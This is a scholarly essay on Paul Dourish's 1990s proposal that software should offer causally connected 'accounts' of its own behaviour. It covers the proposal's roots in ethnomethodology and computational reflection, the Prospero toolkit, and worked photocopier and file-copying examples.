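# Paul Dourish's "Accounting for System Behaviour" and systems that explain their own actions

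## The sociology and the software research behind the argument

In the mid-1990s the computer scientist Paul Dourish proposed that a program should give its users "accounts", representations of its activity that stay connected to what the program is actually doing. When the usual routine failed and users had to decide for themselves what to do next, they could consult an account and sometimes use it to change the program's behaviour.

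Dourish presented the proposal in *Accounting for System Behaviour* (1995) at a conference in Aarhus, while he was a researcher at Rank Xerox's Cambridge laboratory (EuroPARC) and a doctoral student at University College London. According to the biography for his Stanford talk *Accounting for System Action* (1996), he spent seven years at EuroPARC and joined Apple's research laboratories in July 1996. He later moved to Xerox PARC in Palo Alto, California. Most of the people whose work he drew on had also worked at Xerox: Lucy Suchman, who studied how people use machines, the sociologist Graham Button, and the computer scientists Brian Cantwell Smith and Gregor Kiczales. The proposal combines a sociological idea with a programming technique, both developed by others.

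### Accountability and situated action

The sociological idea comes from ethnomethodology, the study of how people produce recognisable social order in their everyday activity. Harold Garfinkel developed it from the 1950s onwards in argument with Talcott Parsons, the leading American theorist of the day. Parsons held that people coordinate their actions by following shared rules and norms. Garfinkel thought this assumed what needed explaining. *On “Technomethodology”* (Dourish and Button, 1998) gives the example of someone who calls a plumber about a leaking pipe. The caller wants a dry floor and has no interest in reproducing a social pattern of contracts and paid labour. Garfinkel wanted to know how such calls still produce that pattern, and how both parties can tell what kind of call they are having.

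Garfinkel's answer was that the way people do something gives others the means to recognise what they are doing. He called this property of action accountability. Dourish and Button illustrate it with a greeting. The word "hello" is not always a greeting, since people also use it to request attention, signal surprise or express derision. A speaker produces a greeting by saying "hello" at the point in a conversation where a greeting belongs, and the listener recognises it from its position, without needing an explanation afterwards. On Garfinkel's view, the speaker's method for producing the greeting is the same as the listener's method for recognising it.

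In Garfinkel's sense, an action is accountable when others can observe it and report it as the action it is, so an insult is as accountable as an apology. The term has nothing to do with blame or liability, although in ordinary English an accountable person is someone who must answer for what they have done. Dourish and Button address this potential misunderstanding in a footnote.

Suchman applied this way of thinking to people and machines. Her book *Plans and Situated Actions* appeared in 1987, two years after a Xerox PARC research report with the same title. She challenged the assumption, common in artificial intelligence and interface design, that people act by forming a plan and then executing it. In the report, Suchman (1985) observed that researchers in artificial intelligence took plans as models for action, and she questioned their use of the word "model". In a loose sense, a model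 is anything that stands for something else. In the strict sense, it has the same structure as the thing it represents, as a model of a DNA molecule does. No one can assume that a plan has the same structure as the activity that follows it.

Suchman's view, called situated action, is that people work out what to do from the circumstances at hand. Plans still matter in her account of work, as one resource among several that people use to steer what they do from moment to moment. Readers have often taken her to be saying that there are no plans at all, and she spent much of the next decade correcting them. Her detailed evidence came from a laboratory study of people using a complex photocopier, which Dourish and Button concede is hardly the natural setting that ethnomethodologists prefer. The book was still very influential. Eleven of the twelve essays in a 1995 collection on social approaches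 to human-computer interaction cited it or her later work.

Dourish saw a resulting tension in interface design. Designers had traditionally treated an interface as a guide through a regular, well-understood sequence of steps, but if work is improvised, such a guide leaves people without help exactly when they step outside the sequence. He concluded that designers should worry less about encoding the process and more about giving people information they can use to make their own decisions. He recognised that designers could not supply all of it, since much of what people rely on comes from their colleagues and organisation and never passes through the machine. Dourish also extended the idea of accountability to programs, whereas Garfinkel was describing people, and he and Button openly call the word "account" a metaphor.

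### Abstraction barriers and reflection

The programming technique starts from how programmers divide software into parts. A window system, for example, is the part that draws windows on a screen. It gives other programs operations such as creating a window, drawing in it and destroying it, and hides the code that carries them out. Programmers call the boundary between the operations and the hidden code an abstraction barrier, and a program that uses the operations a client.

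Because of the barrier, whoever writes the client needs to understand only the operations, so programmers can build very large systems without anyone having to grasp every detail. They can also replace parts, since the client will work unchanged with a new window system that performs the same operations. This arrangement assumes that the hidden details do not matter to the client, which Dourish thought was often false. He compared software components to icebergs, whose submerged part matters just as much as the visible part to anyone steering near them.

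Dourish and Button use the window system to show why. Suppose a programmer needs many separate objects on the screen. If creating a window is fast and takes little memory, she can use a window for each object. Otherwise, she would do better to create one large window and manage the space inside it herself. She needs to know how much time and memory windows take to choose between these designs, but the list of operations doesn't include that information.

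In his doctoral thesis, *Open Implementation and Flexibility in CSCW Toolkits* (1996), Dourish borrowed a more extreme version from Kiczales. A spreadsheet cell looks like a small window, since it is a rectangle that displays text and responds to the mouse and keyboard. A programmer could therefore make each cell a window, but a spreadsheet of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns would need a million of them, and on a conventional window system it would almost certainly fail or run far too slowly. So she writes her own code for cells inside a single window, and rebuilds much of what the window system already does.

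Better documentation would solve this only in part, because some of the relevant facts arise only while the system is running. Most network software, for example, adapts to the current level of traffic without measuring it directly. Documentation can also warn programmers that windows use a lot of resources, but it cannot reduce that use. The developers of the window system cannot solve the problem by making a better choice, because a word processor needs a few large windows and the spreadsheet needs a million tiny ones, and favouring one makes the other perform worse. Kiczales and his colleague Andreas Paepcke called this a mapping dilemma, and Dourish concluded from it that the fault lies in the standard model of abstraction, however well people apply it.

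The technical basis for an answer came from research on programming languages. In 1982 Smith set out the principle of computational reflection, a program's ability to hold, inspect and change a representation of its own behaviour, and built it into a language called 3-Lisp. An ordinary Lisp program runs by means of an interpreter, a second program that works through the first and keeps records such as where each procedure was called from and what each variable currently stands for. The running program normally has no access to these records, but a 3-Lisp program does. A statistics program written in 3-Lisp, for example, will mostly compute with data points and standard deviations, but it can also compute with the records of its own execution.

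The 3-Lisp interpreter is itself a 3-Lisp program, so it must have its own interpreter, which must have another, and so on without end. Smith and Jim des Rivières made this practical with an interpreter that creates each further level only when a program needs it.

Dourish relied most on the feature of reflection called causal connection, a two-way link between a system and its representation of itself. A change in the system's behaviour changes the representation, and vice versa. A printed manual isn't linked to the system in either direction. A log file is linked in only one, since it records what the program does, but editing it doesn't change the program. Programmers call inspecting the representation "introspection" and changing it "intercession".

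Reflection remained a fairly abstract research topic until Kiczales and others used it in the Common Lisp Object System, part of a standard programming language. To make certain objects behave differently, a programmer can replace one internal step of the language for those objects and keep the default for everything else. Kiczales then developed a general approach he called open implementation, which keeps a component's ordinary interface and adds a second one for viewing and adjusting how the component does its work. The spreadsheet's programmer could still create windows in the usual way and use the second interface to make the system handle them in a way that suits a million identical cells.

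This makes the client depend on the component's insides, which could lose the benefits of the barrier. Kiczales's approach limits the loss by showing a simplified model of how any such component works, its inherent structure, instead of the code of one particular version. Developers can still replace the code if the new version fits the model. How much protection this gives must depend on how well the model is chosen.

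### The Prospero thesis

Dourish's largest practical experiment with these ideas was Prospero, the toolkit he built for his thesis, which he submitted in June 1996. A toolkit is a library of parts from which programmers assemble applications. Prospero was for collaborative applications, in which several people work on the same material from different computers. Researchers call this field computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW).

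The argument of the thesis has four steps. The first is that the internal workings of a collaborative system affect how people can work together. A toolkit might keep a single copy of a shared document and process everyone's changes in turn, make people lock a passage before they edit it, or let them all change their own copies and settle the conflicts later. This choice lies below the abstraction barrier, yet it determines whether two people can write at the same time. Dourish had some evidence for this step from a 1992 experiment with Victoria Bellotti, in which groups writing together organised their work around such details. The second step is that the case against conventional abstraction therefore applies to CSCW. The third is that a programmer can use open implementation to build a toolkit, and the fourth is that this toolkit will be markedly more flexible than its predecessors.

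Prospero treats each person's work as a stream of actions. Streams may diverge for a while before the toolkit reconciles them. To limit the divergence, a client can submit a "promise" describing the kinds of change it is about to make, and receive a "guarantee" of how consistent the results will be when the streams are next reconciled. An ordinary lock is a special case that pairs exclusive control with full consistency. Programmers can redefine each of these elements to fit their application.

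Dourish tested the toolkit on two very different applications. Eureka is a shared drawing editor. Every participant's machine holds a complete copy of the drawing, and anyone may change anything. The copies synchronise automatically after a fixed number of commands, so people see one another's work more or less as it happens. Bugspray is a database for a customer-support department. The main copy sits on a central server, and people work separately until they choose to synchronise. Bugspray also needs its own rules about who may do what. One person can edit the contents of records while another links records together, but two people who edit at once, or link at once, may make incompatible changes. Dourish expressed these rules as promises, in a few lines of code. The two applications use different kinds of stream, whose code differs by three lines.

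This is good evidence that one toolkit can support very different designs without much extra work, at least when the programmer knows the toolkit from the inside. The comparison with six earlier toolkits rests on reasoning about their designs. We can't tell from either application whether the people drawing polygons or logging bugs would benefit from seeing how the software works. Prospero also had no support for switching a running application from one kind of synchronisation to another, so a programmer could do this only by exploiting a facility of the Lisp language. But accounts have to be available while the program is running, because that is when people need them.

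### Two strands of one project

Dourish appears to have worked on Prospero and accounts in parallel, rather than finishing Prospero and then extending the idea from programmers to users. Naver Labs Europe's *Metalevel Representations in Interactive Systems*, an old Xerox project page, describes Prospero and the view of reflective representations as accounts as two concurrent strands of work. Dourish's thesis discusses accounts only in its closing pages on future work, where he describes them as something he had been investigating elsewhere.

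Both strands grew out of Dourish's early work on reflection and CSCW. He was writing reports on these subjects by 1992, before he had finished the toolkit or written the first paper on accounts. The strands also share a premise. In *Developing a Reflective Model of Collaborative Systems*, a 1995 journal article from the Prospero work, he argued that designers could not meet the sociologists' criticisms merely by changing their design process, and would have to change the structure of the systems they built. Xerox had a commercial interest in both strands. The project page mentions carrying the work into the company's document products, which may be why the first worked example of an account is a photocopier.

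The earliest text on accounts that the page lists is "Accounting for System Action", which Dourish wrote for a workshop in Schaerding, Austria, in May 1994. The Aarhus paper followed in August 1995. Two joint papers came out in 1996. In one, Dourish and Button introduced "technomethodology", their name for building system design on the basic concepts of ethnomethodology. In the other, *Organising User Interfaces Around Reflective Accounts*, Dourish, Adler and Smith put the case to specialists in reflection. Annette Adler worked on systems architecture at Xerox, and Smith had devised 3-Lisp. The three wrote that reflection was the only computational model they had so far encountered with the power to address the problem.

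Dourish confirms in *Publications*, his list of works, that the Aarhus paper came out again in 1997, under the same title, as a chapter in Morten Kyng and Lars Mathiassen's *Computers and Design in Context*. The long article with Button followed in the journal *Human-Computer Interaction* in 1998. The emphasis shifts over these years from software architecture towards sociological theory, but the definition of an account hardly changes. The 1996 paper with Adler and Smith repeats the Aarhus wording almost exactly.

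## What an account is and which problem it solves

When people improvise their work, much of the information they need is about the machine they are using. In his 1995 paper, Dourish listed the questions they ask about what the system is doing, how much it has done, and what it will do next. Dourish, Adler and Smith restated the argument a year later and added the question "Why did it do that?"

Most users care about the answers only because of what they mean for their own work. Someone copying handouts for a meeting wants to know whether they will be ready, so she needs to relate the state of the copier to the state of her work. She can do that only if she has some idea of how a copier works. The idea may be crude or even wrong, but without one she can't interpret what she sees and hears. Dourish compared this to driving, where the sound of the engine helps only a driver who has some idea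 of how its pitch relates to the engine's speed.

People form ideas about how a system works from experience, colleagues' stories, manuals and a general familiarity with how physical things behave, as well as from the system itself. With a mechanical device, they can see wheels turn and paper go in and come out, and sometimes they can smell it. They can't observe software in this way, so what they learn from the system itself comes through the user interface. Dourish called this "the story the system tells about itself". It includes hints that may be unintended, such as a long pause before a response.

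Users can therefore decide well only if the interface has good information to give them. Dourish asked how the interface gets that information and left aside how it should present it. His question matters even if one does not accept all of Suchman's view of action, because someone who follows a fixed plan exactly still has to know which step the machine had reached when it stopped.

### How an interface finds out what is happening

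The interface is software, often separate from the components that do the work. Dourish described two ways to give the interface information about those components. In the connected strategy, programmers build knowledge of a component into the interface. For example, a control panel for one model of copier can contain the exact order in which that copier prints its sheets, which lets it report progress accurately. But any change to the copier may require a change to the panel. The panel also can't handle a component that its programmers didn't know about, so this strategy doesn't suit general-purpose toolkits, which programmers use to build interfaces for many different applications.

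In the disconnected strategy, the interface has little built-in information about the components, some of which may be newer than the interface. It monitors outside signs such as disk activity, network traffic and memory use, and infers the rest from general conventions about how programs behave. This works with new components, but the inferences are unreliable. A quiet disk may mean a job has finished or is waiting for the network. An inference can fit all the available signs but not match what the component is doing.

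Dourish wanted an interface that was as accurate as one with built-in knowledge but could still accept new components. His solution was to have each component supply the knowledge itself.

### Thirty sheets out of sixty

Dourish illustrated the problem with an imaginary digital photocopier that also prints, scans and faxes. One general-purpose interface, written separately from these services, controls them all, perhaps from across a network. A user asks for six double-sided copies of a 20-page document. Halfway through the job, the copier runs out of paper and stops.

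There are now 30 printed sheets. If the copier finishes each copy before starting the next, they make three complete copies. If it prints each sheet six times before moving on, they are the first five sheets of all six copies, with nothing beyond page 10. Copiers differ, so either is possible, and the user's next step depends on which it is. She can go to her meeting and ask people to share only if the copies are complete. If she moves to another copier, she needs three more copies of the whole document in the first case and six copies of pages 11 to 20 in the second.

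Without an account, the interface has only the user's request, a list of the copying service's operations and perhaps a count of sheets. It can display "out of paper" and "50 per cent complete", and both messages would be correct in either case. With an account, the copying service also describes how it does the job, including the order in which it copies pages and moves paper. The interface can then tell the user that three copies are complete and that the fourth will begin when she adds paper, and offer her ways to continue or recover, without its programmers having needed to know anything about this particular copier.

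The example is most convincing when the user is away from the machine, because a user standing beside it could pick up the stack and look. Dourish warned that an account is useless if the visible path of the paper contradicts it. He also pointed out that people need the same information when nothing has gone wrong, for example to decide whether to interrupt a job for someone in a hurry or to stop and adjust the print quality.

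A later printing standard used a simpler method, without any reflection, to supply the fact that answers the user's question. In 2002, Hastings, Lewis and Bergman's *Internet Printing Protocol (IPP)* defined optional values that a printer could report during a job, including the order in which it stacks sheets, the number of the current copy and the number of sides finished in that copy. In Dourish's example, the total would be 60 sides either way. A printer that completes one copy at a time would report copy 3 with 20 sides finished, while a printer that repeats each sheet would report copy 6 with 10 sides finished.

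The standard works because its authors, who came from Xerox, IBM and Hitachi, could settle in advance which facts about a print job would matter. Dourish wanted an approach that would also work for services whose details the interface's programmers could not know. Accounts would reduce what programmers must build into the interface, but it would still need some agreed vocabulary to interpret a new service's description of itself. He suggested relationships such as "precedes", "controls" and "invokes", but did not work out a format.

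### The properties of an account

An account is a representation that a system offers of its own behaviour and that is causally connected to that behaviour. Dourish regarded it as technically the same as the self-representation in a reflective program. He chose the new word to draw attention to how people and other software could use accounts.

An account is explicit. It exists as data in the running system, and other software can work with it. A technician's explanation of the copier, however good, is not an account. The account must also be part of the system it describes. A separate program that monitored the copier and worked out a description would repeat the disconnected strategy.

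An account describes a system's behaviour as well as its structure. For a copier, it shows the order of the steps and what causes each one, in addition to the scanner, rollers and paper tray that a parts diagram would show. Dourish's most important requirement is that the account be able to explain every state of the system that an outside observer can see. If the copier can stop with 30 sheets printed, the account must show how it reached that state.

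Accounts are also partial, since they show a component's inherent structure and leave out the rest. How much they leave out can vary with the situation and the recipient. The person with the handouts needs to know about sheets and copies, a repair technician needs to know about rollers, and another piece of software may need different information. Dourish compared this to "recipient design", conversation analysts' term for how speakers fit what they say to a particular listener. The ordinary interface stays in place, and users turn to the account when they want to understand something.

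Finally, users can control the system through its account, because the causal connection runs in both directions. Suppose a copier has stopped with six half-copies of a ten-sheet document, and the user finds only 15 more sheets of paper. If the machine continues in its usual order, it will print the sixth sheet six times, the seventh six times and the eighth three times, and she will have no complete copy. If she uses the account to change the order, it can print sheets six to ten three times each, giving her three complete copies.

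Unlike a progress report, an account lets users change what the system does. Under the printing standard, as Hastings and colleagues defined it, a client could choose the order of the sheets when it submitted a job, but the progress values were only for monitoring. With an account, users can still change only what it has terms for. An account of sheets and copies would let them reorder the sheets, but not adjust the temperature at which the copier fixes the toner.

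### Accuracy without literal truth

Dourish's most contestable claim is that an account need not be "true" in an absolute sense. The copier's account might show it processing one sheet at a time, although even fairly simple copiers usually work on several at once to save time. Dourish considered the one-sheet account valid as long as the copier could reach a state that the account covers whenever a user or the interface might intervene. For example, if someone presses "stop" while three sheets are moving through the machine, it could finish all three before it halts. The user would then find only finished sheets, as she would expect from the account.

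He explained this by distinguishing accuracy from precision. An account is accurate if it is correct in its own terms, and more precise the more detail it gives. It must always be accurate, but designers can make it less precise to leave the system more freedom in how it works. Throughout, the system must be able to explain its actions in terms of the account, or at least offer a new account compatible with those it has already given. Dourish called this property "accountability". He described it as "constructed consistency", since the system may have to do extra work to keep its behaviour and its account consistent.

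Programmers had already built something close to this. *Debugging Optimized Code with Dynamic Deoptimization* (Hölzle, Chambers and Ungar, 1992) describes a debugger for the programming language Self. A debugger lets programmers stop a program and inspect it, and they expect to find it running as they wrote it, but Self's compiler rearranged the code to make it faster. When a programmer stopped the program, the system converted the part being inspected back into a form that matched the source code. It could do this only at certain points, and the compiler was free to rearrange the code between them. Programmers could not tell that the program stopped only at those points. They could also change the program while it was running and see the effect immediately, so the connection between the source code and the running program worked in both directions.

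One objection is that Dourish's condition lets designers present whatever simple story suits them, provided that the system never contradicts it. Interfaces already mislead people. In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) argued that deception exists throughout the field, and called it benevolent when it aims to benefit the user as well as the developer. The one-sheet copier could be an example of such deception.

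Dourish replies that accountability separates accounts from simulations. An animation on the copier's screen could show one sheet moving while the machine did something different, and nothing would force the two to agree. An account depends on the machine's actual behaviour, and the machine must behave as the account says whenever someone intervenes. This requirement rules out explanations that hold only until someone relies on them.

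But the constraint covers only observable states, and Dourish granted that there is no absolute way to decide which states those are. He thought it depended partly on the implementation and partly on what the user needs in a particular situation. His argument began from the view that designers cannot foresee those needs, so they cannot be sure, before anyone uses the copier, that its account meets the constraint.

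The account that a copier handles one sheet at a time fails when the paper jams. The user has to open the machine, and she finds three sheets where she expected one. Dourish's condition includes interventions that people make out of necessity, so the account fails his own test. The copier could offer a more detailed account after the jam, but this would violate constructed consistency by contradicting the earlier one. The vaguer account "sheets come out in order" would have avoided the problem, because it remains true with three sheets in the machine. Dourish's distinction between accuracy and precision therefore can't justify his example, since "one sheet at a time" is false and not just imprecise.

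The one-sheet account also gives the wrong timing, even when nothing jams. Suppose each sheet takes six seconds to pass through the copier, but a finished sheet comes out every two seconds because several are moving at once. On the one-sheet account, the remaining 30 sheets should take three minutes, but they will take about one. Someone deciding whether to interrupt the job needs to know this. *Debuggers for Algol-like Languages*, a dissertation chapter from Xerox PARC, acknowledges the same difficulty for programs, whose observable behaviour includes things outside the programmer's model, such as timing and the sound of a disk. The chapter deliberately excludes them from the model to avoid restricting how engineers build the system. Dourish can't exclude them so easily, because he requires an account to explain whatever users can observe.

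Dourish acknowledged the role of the designer's judgement, writing in 1995 that an account is still a designed object with assumptions about how people will use it. In *Reconsidering Software Representations*, a short paper from his time at Apple, he also warned that designers can be tempted to treat representations as if they were the things they stand for. He wanted people and systems to keep working to maintain the match between the two. That is a sensible aim, but designers still need a way to decide which simplifications are safe.

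### Three meanings of accountability

Dourish relies mainly on accountability to guard against false accounts, and the term's meaning changed between 1995 and 1998. In the 1995 Aarhus paper it meant constructed consistency, which offers little protection on its own because a false account can be perfectly consistent. Most of the protection comes from the causal connection between an account and the system behaviour it describes.

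In 1996, Dourish and colleagues kept the earlier definition of an account but linked it more closely to accounts in social life. People's accounts, they wrote, carry authority because of the relationships behind them, and others hold people to what they say and do. They argued that the causal connection between an account and the system gives an interface's account equivalent backing. In *Technomethodology* (1996), Button and Dourish also wrote that this connection gives an account legitimacy, but they combined this with Garfinkel's idea that people act in ways that show what they are doing.

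The comparison with social life has limits. A colleague who gives a false account of her work may lose other people's trust, which gives her a reason to be honest. That incentive doesn't apply to a copier, so the user depends entirely on how well its engineers connected its account to its behaviour.

By 1998, Dourish and Button had made recognisability central. They cared less about the account itself than about how it arises in the course of the action, so that users can make sense of what the system is doing as it does it. They concluded that designers cannot produce an account once and for all, because each occasion of use requires its own. In a footnote, they separated accountability from being "held accountable". That distinction fits poorly with the comparison Dourish, Adler and Smith had made two years earlier, which relied on people being held to their words.

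A system could be accountable in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a copier has a consistent, causally connected account that describes only voltages and roller speeds. It would satisfy the 1995 and 1996 definitions but not the 1998 one, because someone in a hurry could not use the account to recognise what the machine was doing. Designers can establish consistency and causal connection by examining the software, but they can find out whether an account is recognisable only from the people who use it.

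## Accounts for users, tested on file copying

In the photocopier example, the account mainly helps one piece of software find out what another is doing. Dourish also had a more radical use in mind, in which people would consult accounts themselves. He illustrated this with the familiar problem of copying files.

Someone copies a file from her own disk to a disk on a nearby server. A progress bar fills to 40 per cent, and then the copy fails with the message "remote volume unavailable". Dourish thought it most likely that none of the file had reached the server, even though the bar might suggest that 40 per cent had, because the computer had read that much from her own disk before it first tried to reach the server. She can't tell from the bar or the message whether her network cable was even plugged in.

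In 1998 Dourish and Button retold the story with a large set of files, which makes the 40 per cent even harder to interpret. It could mean that 40 per cent of the files have reached the server, that the computer has read 40 per cent of them from the local disk, or that 40 per cent of each file has arrived. If some files have arrived whole, the user can send just the others, but if they are all incomplete, she has to start again.

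In a footnote, Dourish described a more dangerous failure. The bar reaches 100 per cent, and then the server reports that its disk filled up after it had written only 40 per cent of the file. A user who deleted her original as soon as the bar was full would lose most of her work.

Dourish blamed file systems for describing copying as a series of reads and writes, whether the disk is inside the computer or across a network. Programmers had made network disks use operations designed for local ones because they thought nobody needed to worry about where a file was. The progress bar usually works well when both disks belong to the user's own machine. Over a network, the interface has no way to represent a partly complete copy.

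### Buckets and flow strategies

Dourish supplied those terms with a simple model. A "data bucket" is any place where data can be during a copy. The buckets at either end are files, and the ones between them are temporary, such as the cache (memory in which the file system keeps data for quick access), the network hardware's buffer and the network itself. The exact buckets vary from one computer to another, but in this model all copying involves a chain of buckets with a rule at each connection for when data move on. Dourish called these rules flow strategies and gave four examples.

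Dourish gave no figures, but an invented example shows how much the buffering strategy matters. Suppose a 100 MB file passes through a single 40 MB buffer on its way to the server, and the progress bar shows how much the computer has read. If the computer sends nothing until the buffer is full, it first contacts the server after reading 40 MB. If it can't reach the server, the copy fails at "40 per cent" with nothing sent.

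Now suppose the server is working and the bar has reached 60 per cent. Ignoring the time data spend on the network, the amount that has arrived depends on the strategy:

| Flow strategy | How the buffer empties | Arrived | Still in the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flush on overflow | All at once, whenever it is full | 40 MB | 20 MB |
| Trickle on overflow | Once it is full, new data push out an equal amount of old data | 20 MB | 40 MB |
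| Chunking on overflow | By a fixed amount, here 10 MB, whenever it is full | 30 MB | 30 MB |
| Explicit flush | All at once, but only on command, here after every 25 MB | 50 MB | 10 MB |

The bar shows 60 per cent in all four cases because it measures reading. If programmers attached it to the other end of the chain, it would show 40, 20, 30 or 50 per cent. Dourish therefore thought users needed to know where in the chain the bar was attached.

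Data that the computer has read but that hasn't yet arrived is in the buckets between, so the amount can't exceed their total capacity. The problem is therefore worst when files are small compared with this temporary storage. A 40 MB buffer can make the bar overstate progress by 40 percentage points for a 100 MB file, but by only 0.4 for a 10,000 MB file. The failure in Dourish's footnote would need more storage than this one buffer, because for the bar to show 100 per cent when the server has written 40 MB of a 100 MB file, the other 60 MB must be in buckets along the way.

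Programmers could solve much of this problem without an account by making the progress bar measure how much of the file has reached the far end. That would suit someone whose colleague is waiting for the file, but a user who wants to remove the disk she is copying from needs to know when the computer has finished reading it. With Dourish's model, an interface could show either measure and make clear which one it was. Dourish and colleagues emphasised this benefit in 1996, writing that the account gives both the interface and the user "a structure and vocabulary" for describing the situation.

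Users could also change the flow by choosing a different strategy. In the invented example, the user could order a flush after the first megabyte and would learn immediately whether the computer could reach the server.

The model is less helpful for explaining causes. It can show how far the data got, but it would need more terms to distinguish an unplugged cable from a broken server. It also has to cover buckets on the server, which the user's computer can track only through the server's messages. If the server confirms receipt while the data are still in its memory, an account on the user's computer may count the data as safely copied even if they never reach the disk. Dourish did not work out how to maintain a causal connection across two machines.

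### Why an account arises while the system runs

Dourish and Button called an account "a run-time phenomenon, not a design-time one" because each occasion of use requires its own. Run time is the period when a program is running. A manual can explain how copying works in general, but the user wants to understand the copy she is making now.

They used this argument to reject the obvious alternative of giving local and network folders different icons. Dourish (2002), in *The Experience of Computation*, pointed out that one folder icon might stand for a floppy disk, part of a fixed disk, a digital camera or a server hundreds of miles away. But according to Dourish and Button, even a hundred kinds of folder would not be enough, because how a particular copy proceeds depends on the distance, spare network capacity, what other people are doing and the file types, among other things.

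That shows that separate icons would be insufficient, but they would at least warn people that a folder is on the network. According to *Conversational interfaces*, an online summary of Dourish's 2001 book *Where the Action Is*, he complained in the book that the system doesn't warn people when they start copying to a network folder, although the copy will take longer and is more likely to fail. He wrote that the features that mattered to him as a user were "hidden by the interface and by the abstraction that it supports".

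An account also differs from an error message. Programmers write error messages for the failures they expect, and users see them only after something has gone wrong. Dourish and Button wanted accounts to help users with ordinary decisions too, and gave the example of a user who wonders, "will this finish before my ride home arrives?" Depending on the answer, she might stop the copy, send only some of the files or find another way to send them.

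A progress bar can badly mislead her. Suppose the 40 MB buffer trickles, the computer fills it in one minute, and the network then carries 1 MB a minute. After 21 minutes the bar shows 60 per cent, so she would expect to wait another 14 minutes. But only 20 MB have arrived, and the remaining 80 MB will take 80 minutes. An account of the buckets would show her that most of the file had yet to cross the network. To estimate the time, she would also need the network's speed, which isn't part of Dourish's model. She couldn't learn from any account whether the network was about to get busier.

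Dourish and Button also distinguished accounts from mental models, which psychologists of computer use had studied at length. A mental model is the user's own idea of how a system works, whereas an account is a model that the system provides. Research on mental models treated people as planning their actions from an internal model. Dourish and Button started instead from Suchman's view of situated action, so they described an account in terms of what the system does, not what the user might have meant.

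Dourish recognised in 1995 that users form their own understanding in response to a system's account of its behaviour. Someone could read an accurate diagram of buckets and wrongly conclude that data in the last buffer were safe. Designers can check that the diagram matches the software, but they would have to observe users to discover this mistake.

### Technomethodology and the objections to it

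Dourish and Button offered the file-copying account as an example of technomethodology. In their 1996 paper, they contrasted it with more usual ways of using ethnomethodology in design. Most often, an ethnomethodologist observed a workplace, then stood in for its workers when advising the designers. Designers could also work from a written analysis.

Button had worked on one such analysis with John Bowers and Wes Sharrock, a study of workers at a printing firm. The workers had informal ways of evening out busy and slack periods. A new system imposed a formal flow of work that left no room for these practices, and the firm missed deadlines and needed a lot of overtime. Dourish and others later designed a more flexible system, Freeflow, to address such problems.

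In technomethodology, designers take a basic concept of ethnomethodology, such as accountability, and ask what it implies for a basic concept of software, such as abstraction, rather than starting from a particular workplace. Dourish and Button, for example, questioned whether a folder should hide how it copies files at all. By contrast, a fieldworker studying one office might have found that people lost files whenever the server was full, and the designers might have added a warning.

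This approach faces a difficulty that Button and Dourish called the paradox of technomethodology. Ethnomethodologists study the details of what people already do, but a new system changes what people do. Part of the answer was that some of the discipline's findings are very general. For example, its model of how people take turns in conversation applies regardless of the speakers' gender, ethnicity or occupation.

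Button and Dourish also distinguished between using abstractions to describe behaviour, as ethnomethodologists do, and using them to generate it, as programmers do. Even putting a letter on a screen requires abstractions such as windows and fonts. They thought that designers who programmed the rules of turn-taking into conversational interfaces had confused the two uses, treating a description of how people keep a conversation going as a procedure for producing one.

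This reply explains how a discipline devoted to detail can offer something general enough for designers, but it doesn't show that a machine can have a property of human conduct. If anything, the distinction makes accounts harder to defend, because they too turn a concept that describes human behaviour into a component of software. The best defence is that Dourish and Button borrowed the aim of helping people make sense of an action as it happens, not a rule that people follow.

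The analogy still has an important weakness, because a greeting is recognisable without a separate description, whereas Dourish's account is a second interface beside the ordinary one. A diagram of buckets beside a progress bar looks very much like a commentary on the action, although Dourish and Button insisted that the account arises in the course of the action and is not a commentary on it.

The practical case for accounts does not depend on the analogy, because a user whose copy failed needs to know what reached the server whether or not a file system can be accountable in Garfinkel's sense. Years later, Button disagreed with Dourish about what ethnography should contribute to design, but he still cited the file-copying case as a good illustration of how ethnomethodology could shape general design principles.

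### Who chooses the vocabulary

The file-copying model suggests how designers can choose an account's terms beforehand, even if the account depends on the situation. They supply the general vocabulary of buckets and strategies, and the running system uses it to describe a particular copy. Dourish and Button called the general model a backdrop against which users could understand the system's behaviour.

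This is a sensible division of labour, but it weakens the claim that an account belongs to run time, because the designers have already decided what it can describe. The bucket model has no terms for distance or other people's network traffic, two of the circumstances that Dourish and Button cited against separate folder icons. A user would see only how distance and traffic affect the flow of data.

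Dourish conceded in 1995 that any view of what is "inherent" in a system is normative, meaning it involves a judgement about what should matter. Designers usually base this judgement on how existing abstractions have failed. He developed the bucket model this way, to make sense of the 40 per cent failure. The model's success with that failure is therefore weak evidence that it would help with a failure he had not considered.

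The model's treatment of names shows how easily a model can leave out a relevant fact. As Dourish and Button noted, the name at the source refers to a file that already exists, while the name at the destination refers to one that won't exist until the copy is finished. They took this as a sign that one account leads to another, and Dourish had set naming aside in 1995. But after a failed copy, a user may well want to know whether the server holds an incomplete file under the right name, since a colleague could open it and assume it was complete.

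None of the papers gives designers a procedure for making these choices. For photocopiers, Dourish suggested starting from "naive xerography", which seems to mean ordinary people's ideas of how copiers work. In 1998, Dourish and Button said they were not trying to develop a method for finding the "right" account.

### Evidence and later systems

Dourish and his co-authors used imagined situations to argue for accounts. Their papers from 1995 to 1998 don't report any study of people using an account. In 1998 Dourish and Button wrote that they were exploring how to apply their approach in design projects and hoped to publish the results later. They cited a 1997 Apple report by Dourish and Curbow, *Exploring the Interface to Accountable Systems*, for continuing work on how accounts should appear in an interface, and listed it as unpublished.

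In a simple experiment, researchers could give some people a progress bar and others an account, interrupt the file copying, and ask them what had been copied and what they would do next. To test the stronger claim that accounts support improvisation, researchers would have to include problems the account's designers had not foreseen.

Around the turn of the millennium, in *Embodied Interaction*, Dourish still described the aim as letting people selectively inspect the behaviour behind an abstraction. He then pursued this aim by other means, building systems such as VaVoom, which runs programs written in Java and displays their behaviour as they run. In *A Visual Virtual Machine for Java Programs*, Dourish and Byttner explained that they ultimately wanted to help ordinary users. For example, someone who could see how much an activity relied on the network and how much on the disk could plan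 her work as she moved between wired and wireless connections.

The first version was for novice programmers. Dourish reported in 2002 that informal experience with programmers had been positive, and that VaVoom was better than expected at making a program's internal behaviour visible. This is modest evidence that seeing a program's behaviour can help people who already understand programming. Dourish also judged the displays "definitely too low-level" for ordinary users, which fits his earlier view that an account should show a simplified structure and not the details of execution.

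VaVoom does not test accounts as Dourish had defined them. Its displays come from the software that runs the program, not from the program itself. Users can choose and adjust the displays, but Dourish did not describe them changing the program's behaviour by doing so.

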